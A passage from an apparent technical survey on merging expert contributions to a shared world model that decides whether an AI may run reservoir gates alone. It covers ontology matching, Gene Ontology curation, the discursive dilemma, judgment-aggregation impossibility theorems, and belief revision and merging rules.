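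The reservoir's "closed" problem is hard for these programs for two reasons. First, both sides use the same word. In a test on ontologies for the circular economy, all four systems wrongly matched some classes because their names shared a word. *OntoAligner-Ensemble* (2026) combines matchers by voting, but voting can't correct a mistake that all of them make. Second, the right relation is "narrower than". In 2025 OAEI added a test that includes broader, narrower and overlapping classes, and the best of five systems averaged 19% on the F-measure, which combines precision and recall. On industrial product catalogues, the best average was 9%.

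Experts can check proposed matches, but their mistakes can make the results worse than no checking at all. OAEI simulates an expert who answers a program's questions with a fixed error rate. On the conference ontologies, a perfect expert raised ALIN's F-measure from 0.67 to 0.79, while one who was wrong 30% of the time lowered it to 0.57. Even with an error rate of 10%, 44% of the expert's "yes" answers were wrong, because most of the pairs ALIN asked about did not match. LogMap asked fewer than half as many questions, and its score stayed between 0.68 and 0.72. An engineer's quick "yes" to a proposed match therefore deserves a second opinion, at least if the match affects a permission. *Crowd-OM* (2026) proposes crowdsourcing these checks, which could help if people's errors are independent.

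### Matchers that use language models

Language models have helped most when they check another program's uncertain matches. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (2026) describes this approach, which placed in the top two overall on OAEI's 2025 biomedical track. When neither system had training examples, LogMapLLM, which adds a language model to LogMap, had an F-measure 1.5 to 4.6 percentage points higher than plain LogMap's on all five biomedical tasks. On the anatomy test, its precision was 96%, compared with LogMap's 92%, with almost the same recall, and its alignment was still coherent.

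Agent-OM gives language models a larger role, and its results varied much more. It came second on anatomy, with an F-measure of 0.92, but scored only 0.21 on a biomedical task about tumours, where LogMapLLM scored 0.78. As the table shows, eight of its 21 conference alignments were incoherent. Its advantage was in matching across languages, where it had the best average on archaeological vocabularies in English, French, German and Italian, though that average was only 0.33. It was also the first system to produce any matches between French and Italian. A shared model of a river that crosses a border could easily have contributors who use different languages.

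Newer language models will probably score higher, but the biomedical answers are public, so a model may have seen them in training. That would not help it with an engineer's private use of "closed". *GenOM* (2025) has a language model generate descriptions of the classes to be matched. This could help where labels are short, but the description of "closed" would be a guess unless B had recorded the watertight definition where the model could read it.

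### Who decides what a term means in the Gene Ontology

Biologists have maintained the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes do, since the late 1990s. Databases for different species used different keywords, which prevented searches across them (Mayor and Robinson, 2014, *Ontological Realism and Classification*). By July 2025 the ontology had 39,906 terms (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025, *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*).

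The Gene Ontology's editors have often found contributors using one term for different things, as with "closed". *How the gene ontology evolves* (Leonelli, Diehl and colleagues, 2011) describes a case from 2001, when the ontology expanded to include plants. The existing definition of "gametogenesis", written with animals in mind, was the formation of gametes, such as sperm and eggs. Plant biologists used the word for the development of a gametophyte, a stage of a plant's life that can produce gametes. The editors made the definition more precise and added a separate term, "gametophyte development".

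In another case, the ontology treated "immune response" and "defense response" as synonyms. But some immune responses prevent a reaction, for example to harmless substances in food. After such counterexamples were discussed at a meeting in November 2005, the editors separated the terms and gave them a common parent. Leonelli and colleagues conclude that changes like these are slow because they depend on the judgement of curators who know the biology.

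Anyone can propose a change to the Gene Ontology by opening a ticket in a public tracker, according to the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Contributing to the ontology*. The proposer can join the discussion there, and the ontology's editors handle the request. The consortium's *Who we are* lists Pascale Gaudet of the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics as the lead for ontology development. To retire a term, editors notify the affected groups and give a reason. Under an older version of the consortium's editors' guide, *Obsoleting an Existing Ontology Term*, editors usually allow seven days for comments and treat silence as agreement.

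Gene Ontology editors stopped merging terms in 2022 and now retire a term and link it to its replacement. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Merging Ontology Terms* describes the side effects of merging. If X and Y become one term, "regulation of X" and "regulation of Y" also become equivalent, and editors have to merge those too. In roughly three years, the editors added 768 terms and retired 4,173. To retire one group of terms about histones, the proteins that package DNA, they had to review more than 2,000 statements about genes by hand. Retiring a term such as "closed" from a world model would similarly mean rechecking every constraint and safety certificate that used it.

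Retiring the word "closed" would be safer than redefining it. OBO Foundry's *Stability of Term Meaning*, a rule for biomedical ontologies, allows editors to retire a term if its definition is too vague or too misunderstood. Under that rule, the reservoir's editors would retire "closed" and introduce "watertight" and "at least 95% shut". Old test reports would still use "closed", so readers would not mistake them for statements about the new terms.

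The Gene Ontology has also tried AI assistance. When several curators evaluated definitions written by language models, some definitions were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed. Aleksander and colleagues have since deployed a more capable AI agent that researches and creates terms using validation software, and were still evaluating it in late 2025. Validation software can detect a malformed definition, but it would accept "a closed valve is at least 95% shut" even if B meant something else.

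Treating silence as agreement is reasonable for terms like "rubidium ion transport", which the editors retired because it described a laboratory test rather than a real process. In a world model, the same rule would be risky if the new meaning let an AI do more than before, and the experts who had used the old term should then have to agree explicitly.

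## Voting on linked statements

Once contributors agree on their terms, voting seems a fair way to settle their remaining disagreements. Suppose the three reservoir experts now agree on what "closed" means but keep their original verdicts, and they vote on each statement separately.

| | R (sensor reliable) | V (valve closes in time) | S (safe unattended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | true |
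| B | true | false | false |
| C | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |

Each expert respects the constraint that S is true if and only if R and V are both true, but the majority verdicts violate it. A and B accept R, and A and C accept V, so a majority accepts each. Only A accepts both, so a majority rejects S.

Legal scholars call this the *doctrinal paradox*, because it can happen to judges who vote on whether a contract existed, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces similar examples back to 1837. The philosopher Philip Pettit renamed the paradox the *discursive dilemma*, since any group that votes on linked questions can run into it.

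The experts could restore consistency by voting only on R and V and deriving S, which would let the AI operate the gates alone. Voting only on S would forbid this. The experts' opinions about the sensor and the valve are the same under both procedures, so choosing the procedure is a safety decision, and people should make it before they know the votes.

The two procedures can differ even more. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example in which workers vote on giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. A majority accepts each of the three conditions for doing so, yet every worker opposes the sacrifice. The same could happen at the reservoir if S also required working gate motors and each expert doubted a different one of the three conditions. Each condition would pass by two to one, and the AI would get permission to act even though all three experts considered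 the action unsafe.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two basic statements P and Q, the statement "P and Q", and its negation. At the reservoir, S plays the part of "R and V". No procedure for turning individual verdicts into group verdicts can meet all four of these conditions:

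- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for every combination of individual verdicts, as long as each person's own verdicts are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- *Collective rationality*: the group's verdicts are always complete (it accepts each statement or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts).
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if people exchange their sets of verdicts.
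- *Systematicity*: the group's verdict on a statement depends only on the individual verdicts on that statement, and it depends on them in the same way for every statement.

The reservoir votes show why the conditions clash. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, and statements with equal support get equal treatment. R, V and "not S" have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or none. Accepting all three breaks the constraint. If the group accepts none, completeness requires it to accept S, but S implies R, which it has not accepted. The argument extends to any larger odd number of experts if they are added in pairs, one who accepts both R and V and one who rejects both, because each pair adds one supporter to each of R, V and "not S". With an even number of experts, the conditions clash when half accept S and half accept "not S", because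 the group must then accept both or neither.

The theorem shows that votes can go wrong, not that they usually do. Majority voting is consistent, for example, if an odd number of experts can be lined up so that, for each statement, all the supporters are on one side of all the opponents. The majority then always agrees with the expert in the middle. The reservoir experts can't be lined up this way. On each statement a different expert disagrees with all the others and would have to stand at an end, but a line has only two ends. If a new test convinced C that the sensor is reliable, C would agree with A on everything and the problem would disappear. Testing and discussion are therefore worth trying first, but a merge procedure also has to work when they fail.

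### Which statements are affected

Later theorems identify when majority voting can produce a contradiction. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) explains that this can happen as soon as three or more of the statements and their negations form a minimal inconsistent set, as R, V and "not S" do. If every minimal conflict is between two statements, majority voting is safe, because any two majorities share a member, who would have to hold contradictory views. For instance, experts could safely vote on whether the valve closes within 60, 75 or 90 seconds. The contradictions that voting can create therefore involve at least three statements, so pairwise checks miss them.

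A richer modelling language doesn't help. According to *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* (2017), any logic that extends classical propositional logic without changing which of its inferences are valid has the same problem. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) is about voting on modal statements, which say what is possible or necessary.

Giving up anonymity doesn't help much either. List reports that for statements linked like those at the reservoir, the only procedures that meet the other three conditions are dictatorships, which copy one person's verdicts, and inverse dictatorships, which reverse one person's verdicts.

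*Independence* is a weaker condition than systematicity and allows more voting rules. The group's verdict on a statement must still depend only on the votes on that statement, but the voting rule may differ between statements. If the group must also adopt any set of verdicts that all members share, dictatorship is again the only option for some densely connected sets of statements. In those sets, a chain of inferences leads from each statement to every other, with the help of further statements. The reservoir's three statements are not that densely connected, since no such chain leads from "not R" to R.

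A veto rule therefore works for R, V and S. The model counts each as true if every expert accepts it and as false otherwise. The result is always consistent, because everyone accepts S exactly when everyone accepts both R and V. In the example, all three statements come out false and the AI may not operate alone. The rule treats "yes" and "no" unequally, which seems right for permissions. However, the model now describes both the sensor and the valve as inadequate, although no expert believes that both are. The rule also fails if the model contains "R or V", because all three experts accept that statement, so it would count as true while R and V both counted as false.

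Merging numerical estimates can cause the same problem. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total is the product of the other two figures. The median output per worker is €106,000 and the median number of workers is 26 million, which imply a total of €2,756 billion, but the median total is €2,900 billion. Using averages instead of medians also gives a total that doesn't match. Hydrologists' estimates of inflow rate, storm duration and total volume could become inconsistent in the same way when merged, and a verifier that also had the equation connecting them would then be working with a contradictory model.

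### What each way out costs

The table shows the results of applying the main procedures to the same three sets of verdicts. It assumes that the gatekeeper refuses unless the merged model establishes S.

| Procedure | R | V | S | May the AI operate alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises first | true | true | true | yes |
| Conclusions first | open | open | false | no |
| More than two thirds must agree | open | open | open | no |
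| Fixed order R, V, S | true | true | true | yes |
| Fixed order R, S, V | true | false | false | no |
| Fixed order V, S, R | false | true | false | no |
| B decides R, C decides V | true | true | true | yes |

Voting on the premises first always gives a complete and consistent result if the premises are logically independent and together settle everything else. It also directs attention to claims that engineers can test. But *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that not every set of statements can be divided into premises and conclusions. People may also disagree about the division. For example, an operator who has watched similar dams through many storms might find S easier to judge than V.

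Experts can also gain from voting dishonestly under this procedure. B believes that the sensor is reliable, but if B voted against it, R would fail by two to one and the AI would not get the permission B considers dangerous. The model would then contain a false statement about the sensor, which could distort other plans. Even if everyone votes honestly, a majority vote for a premise does not prove it. Condorcet's jury theorem, which explains when majorities tend to be right, assumes that voters are competent and judge independently, so copied votes add no evidence.

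*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) points out that if the experts vote only on the conclusion, the model has no verdict on the premises. The verifier then can't use V to check other plans, and nobody learns whether to repair the sensor or the valve. Voting on the conclusion isn't always the cautious choice either. Suppose the AI may operate alone if at least one of two backup valves works. A thinks only the first valve works, B thinks only the second works, and C thinks neither does. The experts reject each valve by two to one, so voting on the premises forbids operation. But A and B both think at least one valve works, so voting on the conclusion permits it.

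A *supermajority quota* prevents the group from accepting an inconsistent set of statements if it requires more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the experts to agree on each statement, where *k* is the number of statements in the largest minimal conflict. For R, V and "not S", the quota is more than two thirds. Any three groups of that size share at least one member, who would have to accept all three inconsistent statements. With only three experts, the quota requires unanimity and leaves every statement undecided. The quota also rises as the model becomes more complex. If S depended on ten conditions, more than 10/11 of the experts, about 91%, would have to agree, so a small minority could block any statement.

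A quota can also result in permissions that most experts oppose. Suppose 40 of 100 experts accept both R and V, 30 accept only R, and 30 accept only V. R and V each get 70 votes and pass the two-thirds quota, while "not S" gets 60 and fails. The accepted statements are consistent, but a verifier will derive S from R and V, which 60 experts reject. A quota is therefore enough for permissions only if the gatekeeper also requires a direct vote on S.

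Under a *fixed priority order*, the group considers one statement at a time and adopts the majority's verdict unless earlier decisions already imply the opposite. If R and V come first, S has to be true, and if R and S come first, V has to be false. The six possible orders give three different results at the reservoir, each identical to one expert's verdicts, so whoever sets the order chooses whether A, B or C prevails. A prevails only if S comes last. *Distance-based rules*, which come from belief merging, need no order because they select the consistent verdicts closest to everyone's votes.

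Groups can also leave disputed statements open. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich, 2026) studies this option for vague words such as "heap", treating each competing definition as a voter. Its theorem applies equally to experts. Under the theorem's conditions, a voting procedure must work for every combination of complete and consistent verdicts, accept whatever follows from what it accepts, and adopt any complete set of verdicts that everyone shares. It must also decide each statement using only the votes on that statement, and let every participant affect the result in at least one situation. If the set of statements includes everything that can be built from its members with "not" and "and", the only procedure that meets these conditions is unanimity, which accepts a statement only when every participant does.

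At the reservoir, requiring unanimity leaves R, V and S open but accepts "R or V", so the model still records that at least one of the two devices is good enough. The gatekeeper would keep a human at the gates. With thousands of contributors, however, almost every important statement would have at least one opponent, and List and Pettit expect such a group to be unable to get anything done. Ignoring some contributors helps, but the result is an *oligarchy*, in which only the unanimous verdicts of a fixed panel count. For the few assumptions that affect permissions, a small panel with publicly known members might be acceptable.

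### Authority over one's own field

Many organisations would let the sensor specialist decide R and the valve specialist decide V. Suppose B is the sensor specialist, C is the valve specialist, and A is not on the panel. B accepts R and C accepts V, so the model implies S and the AI gets permission. But both panel members reject S, because each distrusts the device in the other's field.

*A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proved that this conflict is general. Suppose any two statements under discussion constrain each other, at least given some further statements, as they do at the reservoir. Then no procedure can do all four of these things: accept every combination of complete and consistent verdicts, always give a consistent result, let two people each decide at least one statement, and adopt every unanimous verdict. Giving this authority to two separate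 teams of specialists leads to the same conflict.

They also describe conditions that prevent it. One is that at least one participant defers to the others in their fields. Another is that at least one participant has no opinion on the others' fields and will accept whatever the specialists decide. A third is that the fields have no logical connection, which is unlikely in a model of one reservoir.

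An oversight system could encourage the second solution by letting experts leave statements blank. If B knows nothing about valves, a blank for V is more informative than "false", and B then has no reason to reject S. But if B doubts the valve because of something B saw during a storm, deferring to the specialist would suppress a useful warning. Dietrich and List leave open whether specialists or unanimous groups are more likely to be right, since that depends on how competent each person is and whether their judgements are independent. A gatekeeper should at least ask the panel members for their reasons before granting a permission that they all oppose.

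### Votes on ontologies

*Ontology merging as social choice* (Porello and Endriss, 2014) applies the same theory to formal vocabularies and the facts recorded in them. Each contributor submits a consistent ontology, and the merged ontology consists of formulas chosen from these submissions. Leaving a formula out does not count as a vote against it, since a hydrologist who writes nothing about valves is not denying any claim about them. The contributors must already share a vocabulary.

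The table compares majority voting on each formula with a *support-based procedure*, which adds formulas in order of popularity and skips any that would cause a contradiction.

| Property | Majority voting | Support-based procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity: all contributors count equally | yes | yes |
| Neutrality: formulas with the same supporters get the same verdict | yes | no |
| Independence: only the votes on a formula decide its fate | yes | no |
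| Monotonicity: extra support never removes an accepted formula | yes | yes |
| Groundedness: every accepted formula comes from some contributor | yes | yes |
| Consistency | no | yes |
| Exhaustiveness: no submitted formula is left out that would fit without contradiction | no | yes |

Majority voting can also lose knowledge that every contributor has. Suppose three experts agree that "gate", "sluice" and "penstock" mean the same thing. One records that G1 is a gate, another that it is a sluice, and the third that it is a penstock. All three ontologies imply that G1 is a gate, but each classification has only one vote, so the merged ontology doesn't classify G1.

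Porello and Endriss call the missing property *semantic unanimity*, which requires that whatever follows from every contributor's ontology also follows from the merged one. They proved that only two procedures satisfy it along with anonymity, neutrality and independence. One accepts every formula that any contributor submitted, and the other accepts every possible formula. A gatekeeper could use neither, since even the first would put both V and "not V" into the model.

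The support-based procedure avoids contradictions, but it needs a rule for breaking ties. In the reservoir example, the procedure adds the constraint first because it has three supporters. R, V and "not S" then tie with two each. The procedure adds the two that the tie-breaking rule ranks first and skips the third, so the rule determines the result as much as a fixed priority order would.

Porello and Endriss suggest that ontologies offer a less arbitrary way to divide premises from conclusions, because they already separate definitions from facts about particular things. Contributors could merge the definitions first and then vote on the facts, or the reverse. In the reservoir case, the only definition is the constraint on S, which all three experts accept. R, V and S are all facts about the reservoir, so this division doesn't determine which to vote on first.

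## Belief revision and belief merging

Voting procedures decide statements one at a time, so they need extra rules to keep the results from contradicting each other. Logicians who study belief change instead compare whole descriptions of the world, which keeps the result consistent. They use *belief revision* when new information has priority over what the model already contains, and *belief merging* when no contributor has strict priority.

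### Revising the model one report at a time

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) set out the standard theory of revision in *On the logic of theory change*. The theory goes by their initials, AGM, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* it still forms the core of the field. Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, list its conditions, of which four matter most here:

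- *Success*: the revised model contains the new statement.
- *Consistency*: the revised model is consistent if the new statement is.
- *Inclusion*: the revised model contains nothing that doesn't follow from the old model and the new statement together.
- *Vacuity*: if the new statement doesn't contradict the old model, the revised model keeps everything and adds the new statement.

If the new statement does contradict the model, some belief has to be removed, and these conditions don't determine which one. People have to rank the beliefs by how reluctant they are to give each one up, an order called *entrenchment*. Suppose the reservoir model contains expert A's verdicts, so that R (sensor reliable), V (valve closes in time) and S (safe unattended) are all true, and nobody doubts the constraint that links S to the other two. If a test then shows "not V", S has to be removed too, but R can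 stay, and the result matches B's version. If the report is only "not S", either R or V has to be removed. If R is more entrenched, perhaps because the sensor has a long record, the revision removes V.

Revision can also be described equivalently using *possible worlds*, which are complete assignments of true and false to all the statements. A plausibility ranking places the worlds the current model allows at the top. After a report, the revised model allows only the highest-ranked worlds in which the report is true. Every procedure that satisfies the AGM conditions works like this for some ranking. But Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, point out that the theory gives little guidance on how to obtain the ranking from users, data or experts.

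Revision works badly when several experts report in turn. Each reservoir expert's verdicts allow exactly one world, so the success postulate forces the model to adopt the world of whoever reported last. The AI may operate alone if A reports last, but not if B or C does. Partial reports have the same problem. *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* (2025) states a common condition for repeated revision, from Darwiche and Pearl, under which a later report that contradicts an earlier one leaves the model with the same beliefs as if the earlier report had never arrived. This resembles a last-writer-wins register, although revision also removes statements that depended on the overwritten one.

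*Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011) discusses an objection by Delgrande, Dubois and Lang that there is no reason to prefer the latest report if all the reports describe a world that hasn't changed, and that theorists often fail to distinguish newer information from more reliable information. If one expert is more reliable, people should record that explicitly rather than rely on the order in which reports arrive.

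The objection doesn't apply if the world has changed. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, 2026) distinguishes revision, which corrects a description of a fixed world, from *update*, which records a change in the world. Suppose the model records that exactly one of two gates is open but not which one. If an inspector reports that gate 1 has been open all along, revision implies that gate 2 is shut. If an engineer reports having just opened gate 1, gate 2 may be open as well. Software that treated the engineer's report as a correction would underestimate how much water could be going downstream, so contributors need to mark whether they are reporting a correction or a change.

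### Rejecting reports that are not credible

One way to keep the latest report from always overriding earlier ones is to drop the success postulate, which requires the model to accept every new report. In *credibility-limited revision*, people decide in advance which statements are credible. A credible report changes the model as usual, and any other report leaves it unchanged. *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024) shows that AGM revision is the special case in which every world is credible.

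For oversight, a version with an intermediate level seems more useful, because doubtful reports can then suspend a permission but not create one. In *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023), a report at the intermediate level removes its negation from the model but doesn't enter the model. *Credible Information, Allowable Information and Belief Revision* (2019) calls such reports *allowable*, meaning that people take them seriously without fully believing them. Suppose the model contains V and S, and an allowable report of "not V" arrives. The model drops V, and with it S, so the gatekeeper refuses until someone tests the valve. If the model instead contains "not V" and an allowable report of V arrives, V becomes an open question and the gatekeeper still refuses.

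A report may also become credible once someone explains it. In Booth and Varzinczak's example, it is hard to believe that a five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles until one learns that the king visited a local school that day. Earlier theories usually assume that if a statement is credible, so is everything that follows from it. Booth and Varzinczak drop this assumption, so "the valve jammed" might not be credible even when "the valve jammed because a branch was caught in it" is. This makes sense as a rule for editors, because an explanation gives other people something to check. But credibility in this sense can't be probability, since the longer statement is never more likely to be true than the shorter one.

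Reports can also be partly credible. Suppose a crew reports that it greased the valve and replaced its motor, but there was no spare motor on site. Aravanis and Koutras define a kind of update that weakens such a report before applying it. Here, the update could keep the claim about the greasing and drop the claim about the motor.

Credibility limits have two weaknesses. If people declare "not V" incredible, no credible report can remove V from the model, so a mistake in the list of credible statements would keep experts from correcting a mistake about the valve. Also, if all the experts are credible, as A, B and C presumably are, the order of their reports still matters, because the last one determines the model.

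### Merging all the reports at once

Belief merging combines all the reports at once, so their order makes no difference. Konieczny and Pino Pérez list nine conditions, or *postulates*, for a merging rule, labelled IC for "integrity constraints". A rule "selects" a world if the merged model allows that world.

| Postulate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| IC0 | The merged model satisfies the constraints |
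| IC1 | If the constraints are consistent, so is the merged model |
| IC2 | If the reports and the constraints are all consistent together, the merged model is their combination |
| IC3 | Rewording reports or constraints without changing their meaning makes no difference |
| IC4 | When two reports both satisfy the constraints, the merged model is compatible with both or with neither |
| IC5 | If two groups each select a world, the combined group selects it too |
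| IC6 | If two groups have selected worlds in common, the combined group selects only those |
| IC7 | After someone adds a constraint, selected worlds that satisfy it remain selected |
| IC8 | If any selected world satisfies the added constraint, no new worlds join the selection |

According to the *representation theorem*, a rule satisfies all nine postulates if and only if it can be defined by rankings that meet six conditions. Each collection of reports produces a ranking of all worlds, possibly with ties, and the merged model allows the highest-ranked worlds that satisfy the constraints. One condition is that worlds that fit every report must rank above all others. Another is that if world x ranks above world y for one collection of reports, and at least as high as y for a second, then x must rank above y for the two collections combined.

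The theorem also implies that merging a single report under a constraint is the same as revising the report by the constraint, so AGM revision is a special case of merging.

The usual way to produce a ranking is to measure distances:

1. Choose a distance between worlds. The *Hamming distance* is the number of statements on which two worlds differ.
2. Measure the distance from each world to each report. If a report allows several worlds, use the nearest.
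3. Combine each world's distances into one score. The *sum* adds them up. *Leximax* sorts them from largest to smallest and compares the largest first, then the second largest, and so on.
4. Among the worlds that satisfy the constraints, select those with the lowest score.

The table applies this to the reservoir, first with experts A, B and C, then with a fourth expert who agrees with A on everything.

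| R | V | S | Distances to A, B, C | Sum | Sum with fourth expert | Sorted distances with fourth expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0, 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 2, 2, 0, 0 |
| true | false | false | 2, 0, 2 | 4 | 6 | 2, 2, 2, 0 |
| false | true | false | 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 6 | 2, 2, 2, 0 |
| false | false | false | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 8 | 3, 3, 1, 1 |

The three experts' own worlds tie under both scores. In the merged model, at least one of R and V is true and S is left open, so the gatekeeper refuses unattended operation. This is more cautious than voting on the premises first, which would permit it. With the fourth expert, both scores select the all-true world, so the AI may operate alone, although two of the four experts consider it unsafe.

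The three-way tie depends on the vocabulary. If the designers leave S out of the count because it follows from R and V, the sums for the four worlds become 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the AI gets permission. If someone adds a synonym for S, such as "no human needs to be at the gates", disagreements about S count twice. The sums become 6, 5, 5 and 6, and unattended operation is unsafe in the merged model. IC3 doesn't prevent this, because it covers only rewording within a fixed vocabulary. An oversight system would have to fix the list of counted statements before anyone reports.

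Hamming distance also doesn't account for which statements the experts dispute. In an example from Konieczny and Pino Pérez, two worlds each differ from all four reports by one statement. The reports all contradict the first world on the same statement, but each contradicts the second on a different one. Both worlds are at the same Hamming distance from every report, even though four experts contradicting a world on the same statement is better evidence against it than four unrelated doubts. Rules that compare the disputed statements themselves can distinguish the two cases.

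The *drastic distance* between two worlds is 0 if they are identical and 1 otherwise. Adding a synonym doesn't change it. For the reservoir, it gives the same results as Hamming distance with the original vocabulary, both with three experts and with four.

### Majority and arbitration

Sum and leximax can give very different results. Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe four co-owners of a block of flats who are considering a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. Building two or more of them will raise the rent. Two owners want all three and don't care about the rent. The third wants nothing built and no rent increase. The fourth wants the tennis court and the car park without an increase.

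The sum selects building all three and raising the rent, with a total distance of 5. This is a *majority* rule, under which any group's view prevails if enough people repeat it. The third owner loses on all four points. Leximax selects building either the tennis court or the car park, with no rent increase. It is an *arbitration* rule, designed to keep everyone as satisfied as possible, and here nobody is more than two points away from the result.

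Arbitration suits the owners because they are merging wishes. It would also suit a dispute about how much overflow risk a valley should tolerate. When the dispute is about facts, a compromise can be wrong in a way that no contributor was. Suppose only B and C report. The world in which both the sensor and the valve are inadequate is at distance 1 from each expert's world, while the two experts' worlds are at distance 2 from each other. Leximax therefore selects a world that neither expert believes in. Given this result, the gatekeeper would rightly keep a human at the gates, but engineers might replace a device that works.

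*Disjunctive* rules avoid this by selecting only worlds that at least one report allows, if any such world satisfies the constraints. Konieczny and Pino Pérez compare this to a case where several doctors recommend different treatments, and it is better to choose one than to mix them.

### Silence and consensus

IC2 requires the merged model to include every contribution when the contributions don't conflict. Schwind and Marquis (2018), in *On Consensus in Belief Merging*, consider this essential because it lets a group know more than any of its members. If a hydrologist reports only R and an engineer reports only V, the merged model contains S, which neither could have established alone.

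The same postulate is dangerous for permissions. Suppose one contributor enters S without any evidence, and the others write only about rainfall, perhaps because they never looked at the valve. Nothing contradicts S, so IC2 requires the merged model to include it, and the AI may then operate alone on the basis of one person's claim.

One remedy is to separate the permission from S by adding a statement P, "the AI may operate unattended", and a constraint that P is true only if S is true and the provenance record contains a passed test of the valve. Software would have to check the record, because a contributor who can enter S without evidence could also enter that a test took place. The model could then include an untested claim about the valve without granting permission or listing the valve as defective.

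Schwind and Marquis also study a *consensus postulate*, which requires the merged model to be compatible with every report that is compatible with the constraints. If even one expert reports a statement, the merged model can't contain its negation. This seems to be what a gatekeeper needs, but no merging rule can satisfy the postulate together with IC2 and IC6.

The proof needs only two worlds. Suppose everyone accepts R, so that only A's world and B's world remain.

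1. By the consensus postulate, merging A's and B's reports must leave both worlds open.
2. By IC2, B's report on its own selects only B's world.
3. Both of these results allow B's world. By IC6, merging A's report with two copies of B's must therefore select B's world alone.
4. By the consensus postulate, the same merge must leave A's world open too, which contradicts step 3.

IC6 is the natural postulate to give up, since several other merging rules already fail it. The *basic* merging rule satisfies the consensus postulate and all the others except IC6. It combines the reports if they are consistent with each other, and otherwise allows every world that fits the constraints and at least one report. In the reservoir example with the fourth expert, it leaves S open, whereas the sum and leximax rules accept S.

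The basic rule loses a lot of information, though. If A also reports that the drain valve works, and B and C don't mention it, the merged model won't contain A's claim, because B's and C's reports allow worlds in which it is false. Schwind and Marquis prove that all consensus rules that satisfy IC0 and IC8 are weak in this way.

They therefore propose rules that also give up IC8. One rejects a world only if another world is at least as close to every report and closer to at least one. With Hamming distance, this rule keeps A's claim about the drain valve and leaves S open. But it no longer rules out that both the sensor and the backup valve are inadequate, because that world is closer to B and to C than A's world is. That loss seems acceptable for a gatekeeper. The larger problem is that one mistaken contributor among thousands could keep S open indefinitely.

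### Whether merging finds the truth

None of the nine postulates requires the merged model to be true. The best-known argument that groups can find the truth is Condorcet's jury theorem from 1785. If voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

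Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, in *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging*, extend the theorem to experts who leave several worlds open. If the experts are independent and equally reliable, and each is more likely to include the true world in their report than any particular false one, then the world that fits the most reports is almost certainly the true one when the group is large enough. Merging with the drastic distance and the sum selects the world that fits the most reports, so it finds the true world under these conditions, but merging with Hamming distance and either the sum or leximax does not.

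In the reservoir example, suppose the all-true world is correct, and each expert reports it with probability 28% and each of the other three worlds with probability 24%. The average Hamming distance from a report is 1.68 for the true world but only 1.28 for B's world and for C's, which lie between the extremes. Adding experts would make the sum more certain to select the wrong worlds.

Leximax can fail even when almost everyone is right. Suppose 100 experts agree with A, and one thinks both devices are inadequate. The all-true world is at distance 3 from that one expert's report, while B's and C's worlds are at most 2 from every report. Leximax therefore selects B's and C's worlds, which none of the 101 experts believes in. Such arbitration rules seem unsuitable for factual claims.

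Some evidence favours the sum with Hamming distance. Everaere and colleagues cite work by Pigozzi and Hartmann on votes like those at the reservoir, where this method usually found the truth more often than other voting procedures if the voters were mildly reliable. The failure above occurs only if experts are just slightly more likely to report the truth than any one alternative.

Everaere and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of reports for each group size to see how many experts the drastic distance needs. The simulations used seven yes-or-no statements, which allow 128 possible worlds. When experts included the true world 90% of the time and each false world 60% of the time, 40 experts were enough for a success rate above 90%. When experts were vaguer and included each false world 85% of the time, reaching that rate took 800 experts. The gap between the two probabilities mattered more than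 their size.

These numbers apply when experts make independent errors, so 40 engineers who all relied on one test report would not be enough. Everaere and colleagues note that extensions of Condorcet's theorem allow some dependence, and also allow voters to differ in reliability if the average is above one half. Karge and Rudolph (2022), in *The More the Worst-Case-Merrier*, go further and allow some incompetent or malicious voters, and they bound the group size needed for a given level of confidence. In their setting, adding voters doesn't always improve the result, even when the group is very large.

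Experts can also find the truth together when none of them knows the whole subject. *Truth-tracking with Non-expert Information Sources* (Singleton and Booth, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who can tell whether a patient has at least one of two conditions, but not which, and a technician who can test only for the first. If the patient has only the second condition, their reports together rule out everything else. If the patient has both, the technician confirms the first, but nobody can determine whether the second is present. This method depends on the strong assumption that people eventually report everything their expertise can't rule out, and nothing else. An interface for a world model could encourage this by letting experts mark several possibilities instead of choosing one.

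### Reliable, unreliable and unknown sources

If some experts are known to be more reliable, a merging rule can multiply their distances by weights. Everaere, Fellah and colleagues add postulates for weighted rules in *Weighted Merging of Propositional Belief Bases*. Raising an expert's weight must never make that expert's view less likely to prevail, and any expert with a high enough weight must be able to impose their view, provided it satisfies the constraints.

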